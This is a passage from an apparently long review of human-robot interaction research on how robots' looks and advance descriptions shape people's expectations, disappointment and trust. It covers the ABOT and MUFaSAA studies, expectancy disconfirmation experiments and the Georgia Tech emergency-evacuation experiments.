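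The researchers then chose 24 ABOT robots from the high and low ends of the three feature groups. Each of 510 people rated the mental capacities of one robot, about 21 people per robot. Robots that looked more human overall received higher average ratings for affect (a correlation of 0.60), moral and social cognition (0.52) and reality interaction (0.49).

Particular features also went with particular abilities, and Malle reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.75. According to Malle and colleagues, a torso, arms and fingers lead people to infer that a robot can perceive, learn, act and communicate, while its face and surface lead them to infer feelings and moral capacities. On this account, people would think that Metal Rebel can get things done and that Flobi cares how they are treated, even though the two robots are equally human-like.

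A robot's looks can mislead people just as a programmed greeting can. Malle and colleagues give the example of Pepper, whose arms and hands appear to gesture and whose eyes and neck make it appear to look at people and follow them. Its makers advertised an "emotional engine", but as of 2020 Pepper had no programmed model of emotions.

The 24 robots are a small sample for such a detailed map, and a correlation of 0.49 in a sample this size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The researchers looked for robots at both ends of each feature group, but they found none with a human-like surface and little face, because nobody puts skin and hair on a robot without giving it a face. They therefore could not test what people would infer from skin alone.

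Editing the pictures avoids this difficulty because a researcher can change one feature and leave the rest alone. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind by Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster. They generated pictures of humanoid robots with and without eyes, and 200 people each rated 24 pictures on questions such as whether the robot could act with self-control or feel fear. Robots with eyes got higher ratings both for acting independently and for having feelings, and the difference was larger for robots that looked like children. In an implicit association test, another 100 people also associated eyes with both kinds of ability. This confirms that a single facial feature can change what people attribute to a robot. The result fits Malle's map less well, because that map links the face to feelings and morals, while here eyes also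 made robots seem better able to act.

The largest test of the map covers all 251 ABOT robots. *Wall-E vs. Terminator* (Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese, 2026) collected ratings from 300 participants, with 30 ratings per robot for agency (the capacity to plan and act) and 30 for experience (the capacity to feel and sense). According to TU Berlin, which has put the ratings online, body parts best explained agency, especially in combination with facial features. This supports Malle's finding about arms and torsos. Experience depended on the surface and the face, as Malle would predict, but also on the body. This disagreement may come partly from definitions, because Giebeler and colleagues counted seeing and hearing as experience, whereas Malle's group found that perception belongs with acting on the world, and so with the body.

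Ratings of agency did not rise steadily with human-likeness. *Wall-E vs. Terminator* reports a dip at a human-likeness of around 75 per cent and compares it to the uncanny valley, the unease that people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. In Malle's figures, two robots that score close to 75, BINA48 (73.0) and Han (77.0), have a realistic face and surface but score only 0.02 and 0.27 for the body. If many robots in that range are heads without arms, people may instead have rated their agency low because they have no arms to act with. Two robots are too few to settle this, but someone could check it using the published scores.

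Looks mattered less in Fortunati et al. (2021). The study showed students several robots of differing human-likeness, explained each one's main features and capabilities, and then asked about its cognitive and emotional abilities. The ratings did not follow human-likeness, and they were low for all the robots, lowest for feeling emotions. The explanation beforehand is an important difference from the ABOT studies, whose participants had little except the picture to judge from. The result fits the knowledge factor in Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory.

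Most of these ratings concern whether a robot seems to have a mind, rather than what it seems able to do. Hu and colleagues come closer to measuring the latter. They added 49 robots to ABOT, most of them from 2023 or later, and wrote a ten-item scale, with six items on whether the robot seems able to take in information and four on whether it seems able to respond. The scale also separates noticing something from visibly showing that it has been noticed. For example, a robot that closes its eyes while its other cameras keep recording can notice something without showing it.

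### Predicting expectations from comparisons and pictures

If looks shape expectations in a regular way, designers should be able to predict what people will expect of a robot before building it. In *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2021) tried to do this with design metaphors, which link something unfamiliar to something familiar, as the "desktop" did for computers. They argued that asking what a robot resembles is easier than comparing hundreds of small features.

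The MUFaSAA dataset contains 165 social robots, which the researchers collected in June 2020, mostly from an engineering society's robot guide and web searches. For each robot they made one picture combining a front view, a side view and a silhouette for scale, which was a person 170 centimetres tall for large robots and an 18-centimetre hand for small ones. They removed the background and anything the robot was holding. They then ran three online studies. In the first, 382 people compared the robots to other things, such as "a dog", "a kiosk" or a robot from a film. In the second, 803 people rated the social impression each robot made. In the third, 805 people rated what each robot could do physically and how closely it resembled the things others had compared it to.

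The 2024 follow-up, *Singing the Body Electric*, tested how well a computer could predict these expectations. Each robot had six ratings, each averaged over about 30 people on a scale from −3 to 3. The computer received up to three kinds of information about each robot: 59 features that researchers had coded by hand, the picture, and the three most frequent comparisons. Pre-trained AI models converted the pictures and comparisons into lists of numbers. A statistical model then learned from 95 per cent of the robots and predicted the ratings of the rest. The researchers repeated this 20 times, holding back different robots each time.

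The baseline for judging the predictions was to guess the average rating for every robot. The table shows how much of the baseline's squared error each kind of information removed, calculated from the errors that *Singing the Body Electric* reports. At 100 per cent the predictions would be perfect, and at zero no better than guessing the average.

| Expectation | Hand-coded features | Picture | Comparisons | All three |
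|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can touch and handle things | 73% | 69% | 2% | 75% |
| Can communicate without words | 60% | 58% | 14% | 62% |
| Can perceive and interpret | 32% | 27% | 6% | 35% |
| Is warm | 30% | 15% | 0% | 35% |
| Is competent | 26% | 32% | 7% | 30% |
| Causes discomfort | 23% | 14% | −1% | 23% |

Pictures predicted people's expectations about as well as hand-coded features, which take much more work to produce. Comparisons alone did not predict any of the six expectations significantly better than guessing the average, a disappointing result for the idea behind MUFaSAA. People may still reason from these comparisons, and the method may be at fault. The language model that processed the comparisons was trained only on text, and the researchers suspect that it missed what matters physically about a dog or a kiosk. They also left out how many people had made each comparison and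 how closely the robot resembled the thing it was compared to.

The table also shows that looks affect some expectations much more than others. For touching and handling, guessing the average misses by about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, and the best predictions miss by about 0.6. For perceiving and interpreting, guessing the average misses by only about 0.5 points, because the robots get similar ratings whatever they look like, and the best predictions miss by about 0.4. So a robot's looks in a picture strongly affect whether people expect it to be able to pick up a cup, but have much less effect on whether they expect it to understand them. According to the Cornell argument, people have far stronger evidence to go on once a robot speaks, which it can't do in a picture.

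All these predictions concern the average person and say nothing about how far two visitors will disagree over the same robot.

### Expecting an ability and wanting it

Long before these databases, Jennifer Goetz, Sara Kiesler and Aaron Powers found in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation* (2003) that people preferred more human-like robots for jobs that call for more social skill. People also complied more with a robot whose manner matched the seriousness of the task. Malle and colleagues cite this work for the related point that the more specific a robot's role, such as nursing assistant or car park attendant, the more that role's norms influence how people treat it.

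People may prefer a human-like robot at the reception desk without expecting it to do the job better. Malle measured the mental capacities that people infer in a home robot and a military robot separately from those they would like each robot to have. Matching a robot's looks to its task can widen the gap between what people expect of it and what it can do. A hotel that does this will put its most human-like robot at reception, where guests will talk to it in full sentences and expect answers. People would consider a plain kiosk less suited to the job, but fewer guests would try to chat with it.

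### Explanations for doing the washing

Another weakness of ratings is that they make people think about a robot's mind when they otherwise might not. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) took an indirect approach, without asking people whether a robot had a mind. Each of its 180 participants in the United Kingdom saw a picture of one of three robots from ABOT, described as an autonomous robot that helps with housework. Toyota's Human Support Robot has a human-likeness score of 9.9, Nao has 45.9, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, has 97.0. Participants read ten things the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each.

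Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. These made up 64 per cent of explanations for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. The rise was statistically significant but small, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Participants were also less likely to expect the more human-like robots to explain an action by saying that the user had told them to do it. If this holds up, people may expect a human-like robot to see for itself what needs doing. Malle's map links a face like Nadine's to feelings, but only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned them. However, housework gives a robot few occasions to mention its feelings.

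The high starting figure of 64 per cent depends partly on the coding rules. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because it implies that the robot had perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implies a wish. A thermostat that displayed "the room was cold" would also count. The rise between robots is harder to dismiss, since the same rules applied to all three. However, the researchers ran about 20 correlations on the explanations without correcting for multiple tests, and about one in 20 would be expected to look significant by chance. Each level of human-likeness was also represented by only one robot, and Nadine differs from Nao in gender and in how eerie people find it, as well as in looking more human.

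Participants' descriptions of the robots suggest that a human face made a robot seem more like a person without making people think it more intelligent. People described Nadine as human-like, and as eerie, far more often than the Toyota robot. But 12 descriptions of the Toyota robot called it intelligent or something similar, compared with nine of Nadine and five of Nao. Kopecka and Such add that they measured the explanations people expect, which may not be the ones people would like or find useful.

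### Talking to the real thing

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who looked at still pictures on a screen, usually for a small payment. They have never been in a room with the robot and lose nothing if they misjudge it. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare real robots that ran by themselves. Visitors to SIGDIAL 2024, a research conference on dialogue, had a two- to three-minute interview with one of two robots. ERICA is an android that resembles a woman and scores 89.6 in ABOT. TELECO is a simpler humanoid with a display for a face. Both ran the same dialogue software with the same gestures and facial expressions, so only their looks should have differed.

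| Average per visitor | ERICA (24 visitors) | TELECO (18 visitors) |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 143 | 109 |
| Hesitations and repeated words | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Complexity of sentences (depth of grammatical structure) | 2.81 | 2.20 |

The visitors spoke to ERICA in more complex sentences and hesitated less. Pang and colleagues suggest that people adjust their speech to what they think the listener can follow, and that the visitors thought the more human-like robot understood more. They attribute the hesitations instead to the extra mental effort of talking to an unfamiliar-looking partner. If they are right about the sentences, this is an example of the expectations gap, because both robots understood speech equally well.

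With 42 visitors and 21 measures, though, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also trained a program to guess from a visitor's speech which robot the visitor had met, and it was right 72 per cent of the time. Their random baseline was right 49 per cent of the time, but always guessing ERICA would have been right 57 per cent of the time. They also chose as the program's inputs the measures that differed most between the two groups, so its accuracy is higher than it would be on new visitors. The result is a promising hint that a working robot's looks change how people talk to it, but a larger study is needed to confirm this.

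A laboratory experiment in Sheffield gives firmer evidence that a real robot's face can change behaviour, though it tested trust, not perceived ability. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) projected eight faces onto the Furhat robot and had 32 people decide how many tokens to give each one. The robot would receive a multiple of those tokens and could return some or none. People trusted faces with round eyes significantly more than faces with narrow eyes, both in their ratings and in the tokens they risked. They could not talk to the robot and never learned what it returned, so they could judge it only by its face.

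In most real encounters people also see how the robot behaves. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) filmed Pepper giving the same cognitive test to an actor in a friendly, neutral or authoritarian style. The styles differed in wording, gaze, gestures, voice and eye colour. Of 43 people who compared the authoritarian Pepper with the neutral one, 36 thought the authoritarian one more capable of having a personality and 33 thought it more capable of consciousness. The friendly Pepper seemed better able to feel joy and pleasure. ABOT would give all three versions the same score because they were the same machine.

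Two further studies suggest that behaviour may matter more than appearance. In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people played games against a person, two robots and a computer algorithm while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They attributed more of a mind to more human-like opponents, but how social an opponent seemed mattered more. Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a robot vacuum cleaner. Their results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities may be stronger cues to a mind than appearance, while appearance may attract more compassion.

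## Expectations raised or lowered in advance: experiments on disappointment and pleasant surprise

Two people who watch a robot do the same thing may judge it differently if one expected more than the other. Some experimenters have tested this by raising or lowering people's expectations before showing them a robot.

### Two predictions about one performance

The marketing scholar Richard Oliver developed the theory of expectancy disconfirmation to explain how customers' satisfaction depends on what they expected.

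Suppose a hotel robot understands 60 requests out of 100. One guest expected it to understand 80 and another expected 40. All these figures are invented. A simple way to write down the theory is:

**judgement = performance + k × (performance − expectation)**

The number k is the weight people give to the surprise. If k is 0.5, the first guest's judgement is 60 + 0.5 × (60 − 80) = 50, and the second guest's is 60 + 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 70. The robot treated both guests identically, but the one who expected less rates it 20 points higher.

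A plausible rival prediction is that high expectations raise the judgement. One reason is confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice and remember what fits their beliefs. A guest who expects a clever robot may remember the requests it understood and blame the noisy lobby for those it didn't. Under this prediction, k in the formula is negative.

| Guest | Expected | Understood | Judgement if k = 0.5 | Judgement if k = −0.5 |
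|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 70 | 50 |

The other reason is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief changes people's behaviour and so makes the belief come true. The hopeful guest may speak clearly and try again after a failure, so the robot understands more of what she says. Her expectations then affect the robot's performance as well as her judgement of it, and the effect on performance can only happen if she deals with the robot herself.

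The sign of k matters to companies that sell robots. If k is negative, exaggerated advertising attracts customers and also makes them happier with what they bought, but if k is positive, the exaggeration later leaves them disappointed.

### Telling people what to expect

Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, tested the two predictions at Willow Garage, a robotics company in California. They had in mind a buyer who wants to know what a robot can do and doesn't care about its technical specifications. They gave each of 24 participants either high or low expectations, and each participant then interacted with either Sony's robot dog AIBO or the toy dinosaur Pleo.

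Paepcke and Takayama first confirmed that what people were told changed their beliefs about the robot's abilities. They had predicted, from confirmation bias and the self-fulfilling prophecy, that high expectations would lead to better opinions of the robot. But people with low expectations were less disappointed afterwards and thought the robot more competent.

The competence result is more informative than the disappointment result. People who expect little can hardly be very disappointed, so a difference in disappointment follows almost by definition. But low expectations don't guarantee a higher opinion of what the robot can do, and the rival theory predicts a lower one.

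However, the experiment had only about six people for each of its four combinations of robot and expectation, so it compared high and low expectations in two groups of about 12. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. A significant result from so few people often exaggerates the true effect. Both robots also looked like animals, and people may hold a robot that talks like a person to a different standard.

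### The adaptation gap

Komatsu and Yamada, in *Adaptation gap hypothesis* (2011), made disconfirmation into a prediction about whether people keep using an artificial agent, such as a robot. They defined the adaptation gap as:

**adaptation gap = function perceived after the interaction − function expected before it**

The adaptation gap has the opposite sign to the expectations gap, so it is negative when a robot disappoints. It also compares two beliefs of the same person and leaves out what the robot can actually do.

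Komatsu and Yamada expected most people with a negative adaptation gap to be disappointed and stop interacting with the agent, and most people with a positive one to continue. They expected people to regard the agent as a mere instrument if the gap was zero. In their example, a user expects fluent speech and deft movements from a robot that looks very much like a human, and gives up on it when its speech sounds mechanical and its limbs move haltingly.

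To test the idea, they had 20 Japanese university students play a video game next to a robot. In each of 100 rounds, the player came to three small hills, one of which hid a gold coin. The robot indicated a hill by making one, two or three sounds, and the player could take or ignore its advice. Half the students had an AIBO, which barked, and half had a robot made from Lego's MindStorms kit, which beeped. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots and made their advice correct 60 per cent of the time. Coins were worth one point each in the first 80 rounds and ten points after that, and students could spend their points on stationery.

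Komatsu and Yamada then sorted the students by whether the robot had seemed better or worse than they expected, leaving out one student whose estimate had not changed.

| Average | Better than expected (9 students) | Worse than expected (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Function expected before the game | 42.6% | 68.7% |
| Function perceived after the game | 63.4% | 51.0% |
| Adaptation gap | +20.8 | −17.7 |
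| Change in impression of the robot (maximum score 63) | +4.9 | −3.4 |
| Points won in the game | 145.9 | 138.8 |

The pleasantly surprised students liked their robot more after the game and the disappointed ones liked it less, as the hypothesis predicts. Both changes were statistically significant. Komatsu and Yamada compare this to the finding that people prefer someone whose opinion of them has improved to someone who thought well of them all along.

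If the percentages are estimates of how often the robot would be right, they can also be compared with a known true value, which is rare in this field. The disappointed students began about 9 points too high and ended 9 points too low. The average estimate across all 19 students was 56 per cent before the game and 57 per cent after it, so the group as a whole appears to have been nearly right from the start and to have learned nothing.

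But Komatsu and Yamada formed the pleased and disappointed groups afterwards, from the students' own answers, instead of assigning students to them in advance. This alone could produce much of the pattern. A student who happened to guess very high at the start had more room to come down, so was more likely to end up in the disappointed group. The impression questionnaire also asked whether students had confidence in the robot and could leave important tasks to it. These questions are so close to asking how well the robot works that the two sets of answers would probably have been correlated anyway.

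Judging by their scores, the disappointed students seem to have kept following the robot's advice. A player who always took it could expect to win about 168 points, and one who guessed without it about 93. The disappointed students averaged 138.8, the score expected from taking the advice roughly three times out of four. The pleasantly surprised students averaged only seven points more, which was not a significant difference. In a follow-up experiment that counted accepted suggestions, however, people with a positive adaptation gap accepted significantly more of them. So disappointment may make people listen to a robot somewhat less, but it didn't make these students stop, perhaps because the advice was still worth money to them.

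In this experiment, appearance had no detectable effect on expectations, and students expected about as much of the Lego machine as of the robot dog. Komatsu and Yamada concluded that people's mental models are too diverse for a robot's looks to produce a uniform expectation, but their experiment could not really show this. Individual adaptation gaps had a standard deviation of more than 20 points and each robot had only ten students, so even a sizeable effect of appearance could have gone unnoticed.

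### Two robots make mistakes in a museum

*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that, like Paepcke and Takayama's, randomly assigned people to high or low expectations. About 600 people took part online and watched short videos of Pepper and Furhat.

The researchers first checked that a video could change what people thought of a robot. Each of 200 participants watched a two- to three-minute video of one robot working in a restaurant. Pepper was a waiter, and Furhat asked customers whether they were satisfied. In one version of each video, the robot did everything right. In the other, it failed to understand speech, shut down mid-task and behaved rudely. Furhat interrupted a customer and kept asking the person to come closer, while Pepper drove between two people who were talking and spoke with its back to the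 customers.

| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | After the flawless video | After the video with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Furhat: perceiving and interpreting | 4.0 | 2.85 |
| Furhat: expressiveness | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| Pepper: perceiving and interpreting | 3.71 | 2.71 |
| Pepper: expressiveness | 4.0 | 2.6 |

All four differences were significant, so the videos shifted expectations as intended. But the "high" expectations were only moderate, since even people who had just seen the robot do its job perfectly rated it around the middle of the scale. People who had seen it shut down in front of a customer also had good reason to think less of it, so the videos gave people evidence about the robot rather than a sales pitch.

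In the main experiment, another 415 people watched one of the restaurant videos and then a second video, in which the same robot worked in a museum and made three mistakes. Furhat and Pepper both looked the wrong way while speaking and talked over somebody. For the third mistake, Furhat's voice became unintelligible and Pepper dropped something it was carrying. For half of the viewers, the robot apologised after each mistake and gave the cause in one sentence, while for the rest it carried on without comment.

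The two theories make opposite predictions about the viewers who had first seen the flawless robot. If people react to the surprise, these viewers should have judged the museum robot more harshly than those who had already seen it fail. If judgements shift towards expectations, these viewers should have judged it more kindly. They should also have been kinder if they simply added up the evidence, since they had seen the robot succeed once and the others had only seen it fail.

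When the robot didn't explain its mistakes, neither prediction came true. What people had seen in the restaurant had no significant effect on how they rated either robot in the museum. Perhaps they judged each robot only by what they had just watched, or perhaps both effects occurred and cancelled out.

When Furhat explained itself, viewers' ratings differed in the direction that disconfirmation theory predicts. Those who had seen it fail in the restaurant rated it as significantly more expressive than those who had seen it succeed. They were also more satisfied with its explanations, with a median rating of 3.56 against 3.25 on a five-point scale. For Pepper, neither the restaurant video nor the explanations made a significant difference.

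Yadollahi and colleagues also report that explaining its mistakes made Furhat seem better at perceiving and interpreting, whichever restaurant video people had watched. The evidence is thin, because the comparisons only just reached significance (p = 0.04 and 0.03) and a test across all four groups of Furhat viewers found no significant difference (p = 0.23).

Explanations helped Furhat but hardly helped Pepper. Yadollahi and colleagues think this is because dropping an object is a more serious failure than a lapse in conversation, and one sentence can't make up for it. They also point out that Furhat has an expressive face, which suits a spoken apology. Pepper's face does not move, and its body movements may distract from what it says.

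The scripts suggest two more possibilities. Furhat blamed the visitor for two of its three mistakes, saying the visitor was too far away or spoke too quietly. Pepper blamed the visitor only once, and otherwise blamed its camera and the weight of the object. Yadollahi and colleagues refer to attribution theory, which deals with how people assign blame. On that theory, Furhat's excuses should work better because they shift more blame away from the robot. The explanations also made Furhat's video 30 seconds longer and Pepper's 18, so viewers saw more of Furhat's moving face. This could have raised their ratings of its expressiveness whatever it was saying. An experiment in which both robots made the same mistakes and gave the same excuses could separate these possibilities.

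### Expectations from films

People's existing beliefs about robots can weaken the effect of a three-minute video. For *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students and then surveyed 433 people online to find out where these beliefs come from. Only 46 of the 433 had ever had contact with a social robot, but the respondents knew, on average, seven of 16 films and series about robots and remembered nine of the 25 robots in them.

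Nine of the 13 students interviewed referred to robot films, and seven mentioned a fear that robots would rise up against people. But the students did not expect robots to be like those in the films. Nearly all expected help with housework and cooking. Twelve expected a robot to have no will of its own, and ten expected it to have no emotions of its own. About half would have liked a robot with empathy, although most did not expect one to be capable of it.

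The survey results are similar. People rated robots' machine-like skills at 3.56 out of 5 on average, but their human-like skills, such as feeling pain, at only 1.56. This suggests that they did not think real robots were like C-3PO. The survey was done before robots began to talk using large language models, so people might answer some of the questions differently now.

In Horstmann and Krämer's statistical model, people with more experience of robots credited them with more skill (a standardised effect of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship). People who credited robots with more skill were more likely to expect them in their daily lives (0.60). People who were more enthusiastic about technology gave higher estimates of robots' skills, while those more confident in handling it gave lower ones. The lower estimates fit the idea that people who know more about a machine rely less on what they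 know about humans to judge it.

"Experience" in this model combines films, news reports and actual contact with robots. Films have the most weight and contact the least, but the model does not show the separate effect of films. Horstmann and Krämer also say their study cannot support causal conclusions, because they surveyed each person only once. People who already have high expectations of robots may choose to watch more films about them.

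In a separate analysis of fears, the more hostile fictional robots people knew, the more they expected real robots to turn against humans. The relationship was clear (0.28), but all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 6 per cent of the differences between people.

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, found less influence from films. She asked a roughly representative sample of 410 people in the United States what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named as many robot characters as they could remember, watched a video of a real robot and rated it. The characters they remembered, and what they thought of them, had little to do with how they had described robots. Banks suggests that people who have felt sympathy for many fictional robots may still be quicker to respond socially to a real one, even if their idea of how robots work is no different.

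The order of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Banks asked people to describe robots before she mentioned any characters. Horstmann and Krämer first asked about characters such as the Terminator and Wall-E, and acknowledge that this may have influenced people's later answers about real robots. The studies also measured different things. Banks recorded which ideas came up in people's descriptions, while Horstmann and Krämer recorded how much skill people credited robots with. Films probably do shape what people expect, but it is still uncertain how strongly.

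### Which prediction fits better

The evidence on robots leans towards disconfirmation. Paepcke and Takayama found this effect in a small experiment, and Yadollahi and colleagues found it for one of two robots, only when that robot explained itself. Raising people's expectations did not improve their opinion of the robot's later performance in either experiment.

Grazzini, Viglia and Nunan (2023), in *Dashed expectations in service experiences*, ran a focus group and two laboratory experiments on how customers respond to service robots. Customers responded more negatively to a robot that looked more human, and disappointed expectations explained this better than eeriness did. Komatsu and Yamada had similarly suggested that the uncanny valley might be an adaptation gap, because a human-like robot raises expectations that its behaviour does not meet. Grazzini and colleagues also found that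 the negative effect disappeared when the human-like robot came across as warm rather than competent. Today's robots may meet expectations of friendliness more easily than expectations of skill. The experiments did not measure customers' behaviour, such as whether they come back.

The rival prediction fits the evidence on chatbots better. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a web page presenting a chatbot's capabilities, then used the chatbot for three tasks, which included generating an image to match a target and writing an outreach message for a job. Before and after using it, they rated the chatbot on nearly identical statements, such as whether it would be, or had been, useful. Their ratings reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance.

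These results are compatible if the effect depends on how easily people can tell a good performance from a bad one. Anyone can see that Pepper has dropped something, but it is much harder to judge an outreach message, and a reader who expects a clever chatbot may give its message the benefit of the doubt. If this is right, k in the formula is positive for clear failures and negative for doubtful ones, and a robot that talks fluently but vaguely would benefit from high expectations for longer than a robot that carries things. None of these experiments tested this directly. A direct test would need to vary both what people expect and how obvious the mistakes are.

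In a video study, everyone sees the same robot performance, so any difference in judgement must come from the viewers themselves, including what they expected. In a live conversation, the robot may perform better for one person than for another, which makes their judgements harder to compare.

But expectations can't become self-fulfilling when people only watch a video, because viewers can't help the robot by speaking clearly or trying again. The robot's mistakes also have no consequences for them. Someone who missed a train because a robot gave them wrong directions may be less impressed by a polite apology, and experiments with robots that make mistakes face to face are better evidence of how people react in that situation. Yadollahi and colleagues add that they don't know how long the effects last, because they questioned people immediately after the videos.

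### Low expectations and people who never try the robot

If disappointment harms a robot's reputation and pleasant surprise helps it, a designer might see promising very little as the safest course. Komatsu and Yamada propose something similar, designing agents so that users begin with low expectations and are then pleased. But Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, in *MUFaSAA Dataset*, point out that people who expect too little of a robot will expect it to be useless, so they may never use it and find out that it is better than they thought.

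An invented example shows how much this can matter. One shop describes its robot modestly, and 10 out of 100 customers try it. Eight are pleasantly surprised and keep using it. Another shop describes the same robot as a brilliant assistant, and 40 out of 100 try it. Of these, 24 are disappointed, but 16 keep using it, twice as many as at the first shop.

Experiments in which everyone has to watch or meet the robot cannot show how many people a modest description would have put off. Studies of adoption come closer. *From Failing to Exceeding User Expectations* (Hu, Crisp and colleagues, 2026) examines on a large scale how the size and direction of the gap relate to people's intention to adopt a robot. Size matters because the simple formula assumes that falling 20 points short of expectations reduces goodwill towards a robot as much as exceeding them by 20 points increases it. People may instead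 overlook a small shortfall and resent a large one, or mind a shortfall more than they enjoy an equally large pleasant surprise. A study that records only whether people were pleased or disappointed cannot distinguish these cases.

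## Two robots that make mistakes: a staged fire in 2016 and a conversation in 2026

Unlike the video studies, two experiments recorded what people did when they were in the same building as a failing robot. In 2016, people followed a robot towards an exit during a staged fire, even though many of them had just seen it lose its way. In 2026, people became much less willing to take advice from a robot that had begun to interrupt them and talk nonsense.

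### Trust, calibrated trust and overtrust

Trust involves risk, so a visitor can expect a museum robot to get half its answers wrong without trusting or distrusting it, because a wrong answer does the visitor no harm. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) quote a widely used definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Alan Wagner, an engineer who worked on the 2016 experiment, defines it as the belief that someone will act to reduce a risk one has taken.

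Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. People who trust the robot more than that overtrust it, and people who trust it less distrust it. These three resemble a zero, positive and negative expectations gap, but overtrust can also have another cause. Ullrich and colleagues quote one definition in which people overtrust a robot if they underestimate either the chance that it will make a mistake or the loss that would follow. Only the first error is an expectations gap. Someone who knows exactly how often a robot gets lost may still follow it too readily because they don't take the fire seriously.

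Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, ran an experiment that puts numbers on this. They offered 106 people online a bonus of $1.00 for getting out of a virtual maze quickly, and let them choose whether to take a robot guide. They told participants that people with a good guide typically earned about $1.00, people with a bad one about nothing, and people without a robot about $0.50. If p is the probability that the robot is good, then:

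**expected bonus with the robot = p × $1.00 + (1 − p) × $0.00**

Anyone who cares only about the money should take the robot if they think p is above one half. In the first round, 85 per cent took it, knowing nothing about how well it worked. Only a third of the robots led straight to the exit, so p was really one third, and taking the robot would have cost people about 17 cents on average. They overtrusted it, although they had no way of knowing this. (The researchers paid everyone the full bonus in the end.)

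To study how overtrust builds up with experience, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for four weeks while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants could either go on an exciting day trip with no way to call home, or make a dull drive to another village to check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row, which killed the cat of anyone who had gone on the day trips. Participants checked less and less as the good days added up. Other people's reports and a demonstration of the robot's skill had little lasting effect. Some of this growing trust was justified, since every good day is evidence that the robot works. But a robot that fails on one day in ten has about a one in nine chance of getting through three weeks without a failure.

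### Smoke in the corridor

At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard, Wagner and two graduate students wanted to know whether people would trust a robot to lead them out of a burning high-rise. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Without mentioning a fire, they asked the volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side.

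Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* describes the main experiment, which had 26 participants in two groups of 13. The robot led one group straight to the conference room. With the other group, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. Once a participant was inside with the door shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

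Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which now glowed with red lights and pointed with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The researchers then looked for a failure bad enough to put people off. In one variant, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the alarm towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that 37 of the 42 participants across all the experiments followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, the five who didn't must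 have been among the 16 who saw the worse failures.

| What participants had seen | Participants | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot led them straight to the conference room | 13 | 13 |
| Robot lost its way first | 13 | 13 |
| Worse failures (three variants) | 16 | 11 |

Thirteen people is a small sample. If only three-quarters of the public would follow a robot that had lost its way, all 13 people in a group would do so about once in 40 attempts. But even three-quarters would be surprisingly high, because Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had proved untrustworthy.

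Wagner's explanation at the time was that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do", which would be an expectations gap. The participants' accounts only partly fit this explanation. They said they trusted the robot, but they had been concentrating on it and few had noticed the exit sign, so most weren't choosing to follow the robot instead of the sign.

Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, although they reported more confusion. If they doubted that the fire was real, they were risking little, and by Wagner's own definition they hardly needed to trust the robot to follow it. The researchers had asked them to follow this robot as part of the study, and some may simply have kept doing so.

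However, the robot had to overcome a strong habit. Wagner notes that people in real emergencies tend to leave by the door they came in through, and sometimes crowd together there. In the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, 100 people died. A robot that can persuade people to use another exit could save lives, so a high rate of following is good if the robot is right.

### The same emergency on a screen

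The result surprised the researchers because people had behaved differently in their simulations. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used almost the same procedure in a virtual office. A simulated robot led each online participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of another room. Then a fire alarm went off and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a marked exit was about as close.

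| Share who followed the robot in the emergency | After a direct route | After a roundabout route |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual office (114 people) | 71% | 24% |
| Real building (26 people) | 100% | 100% |

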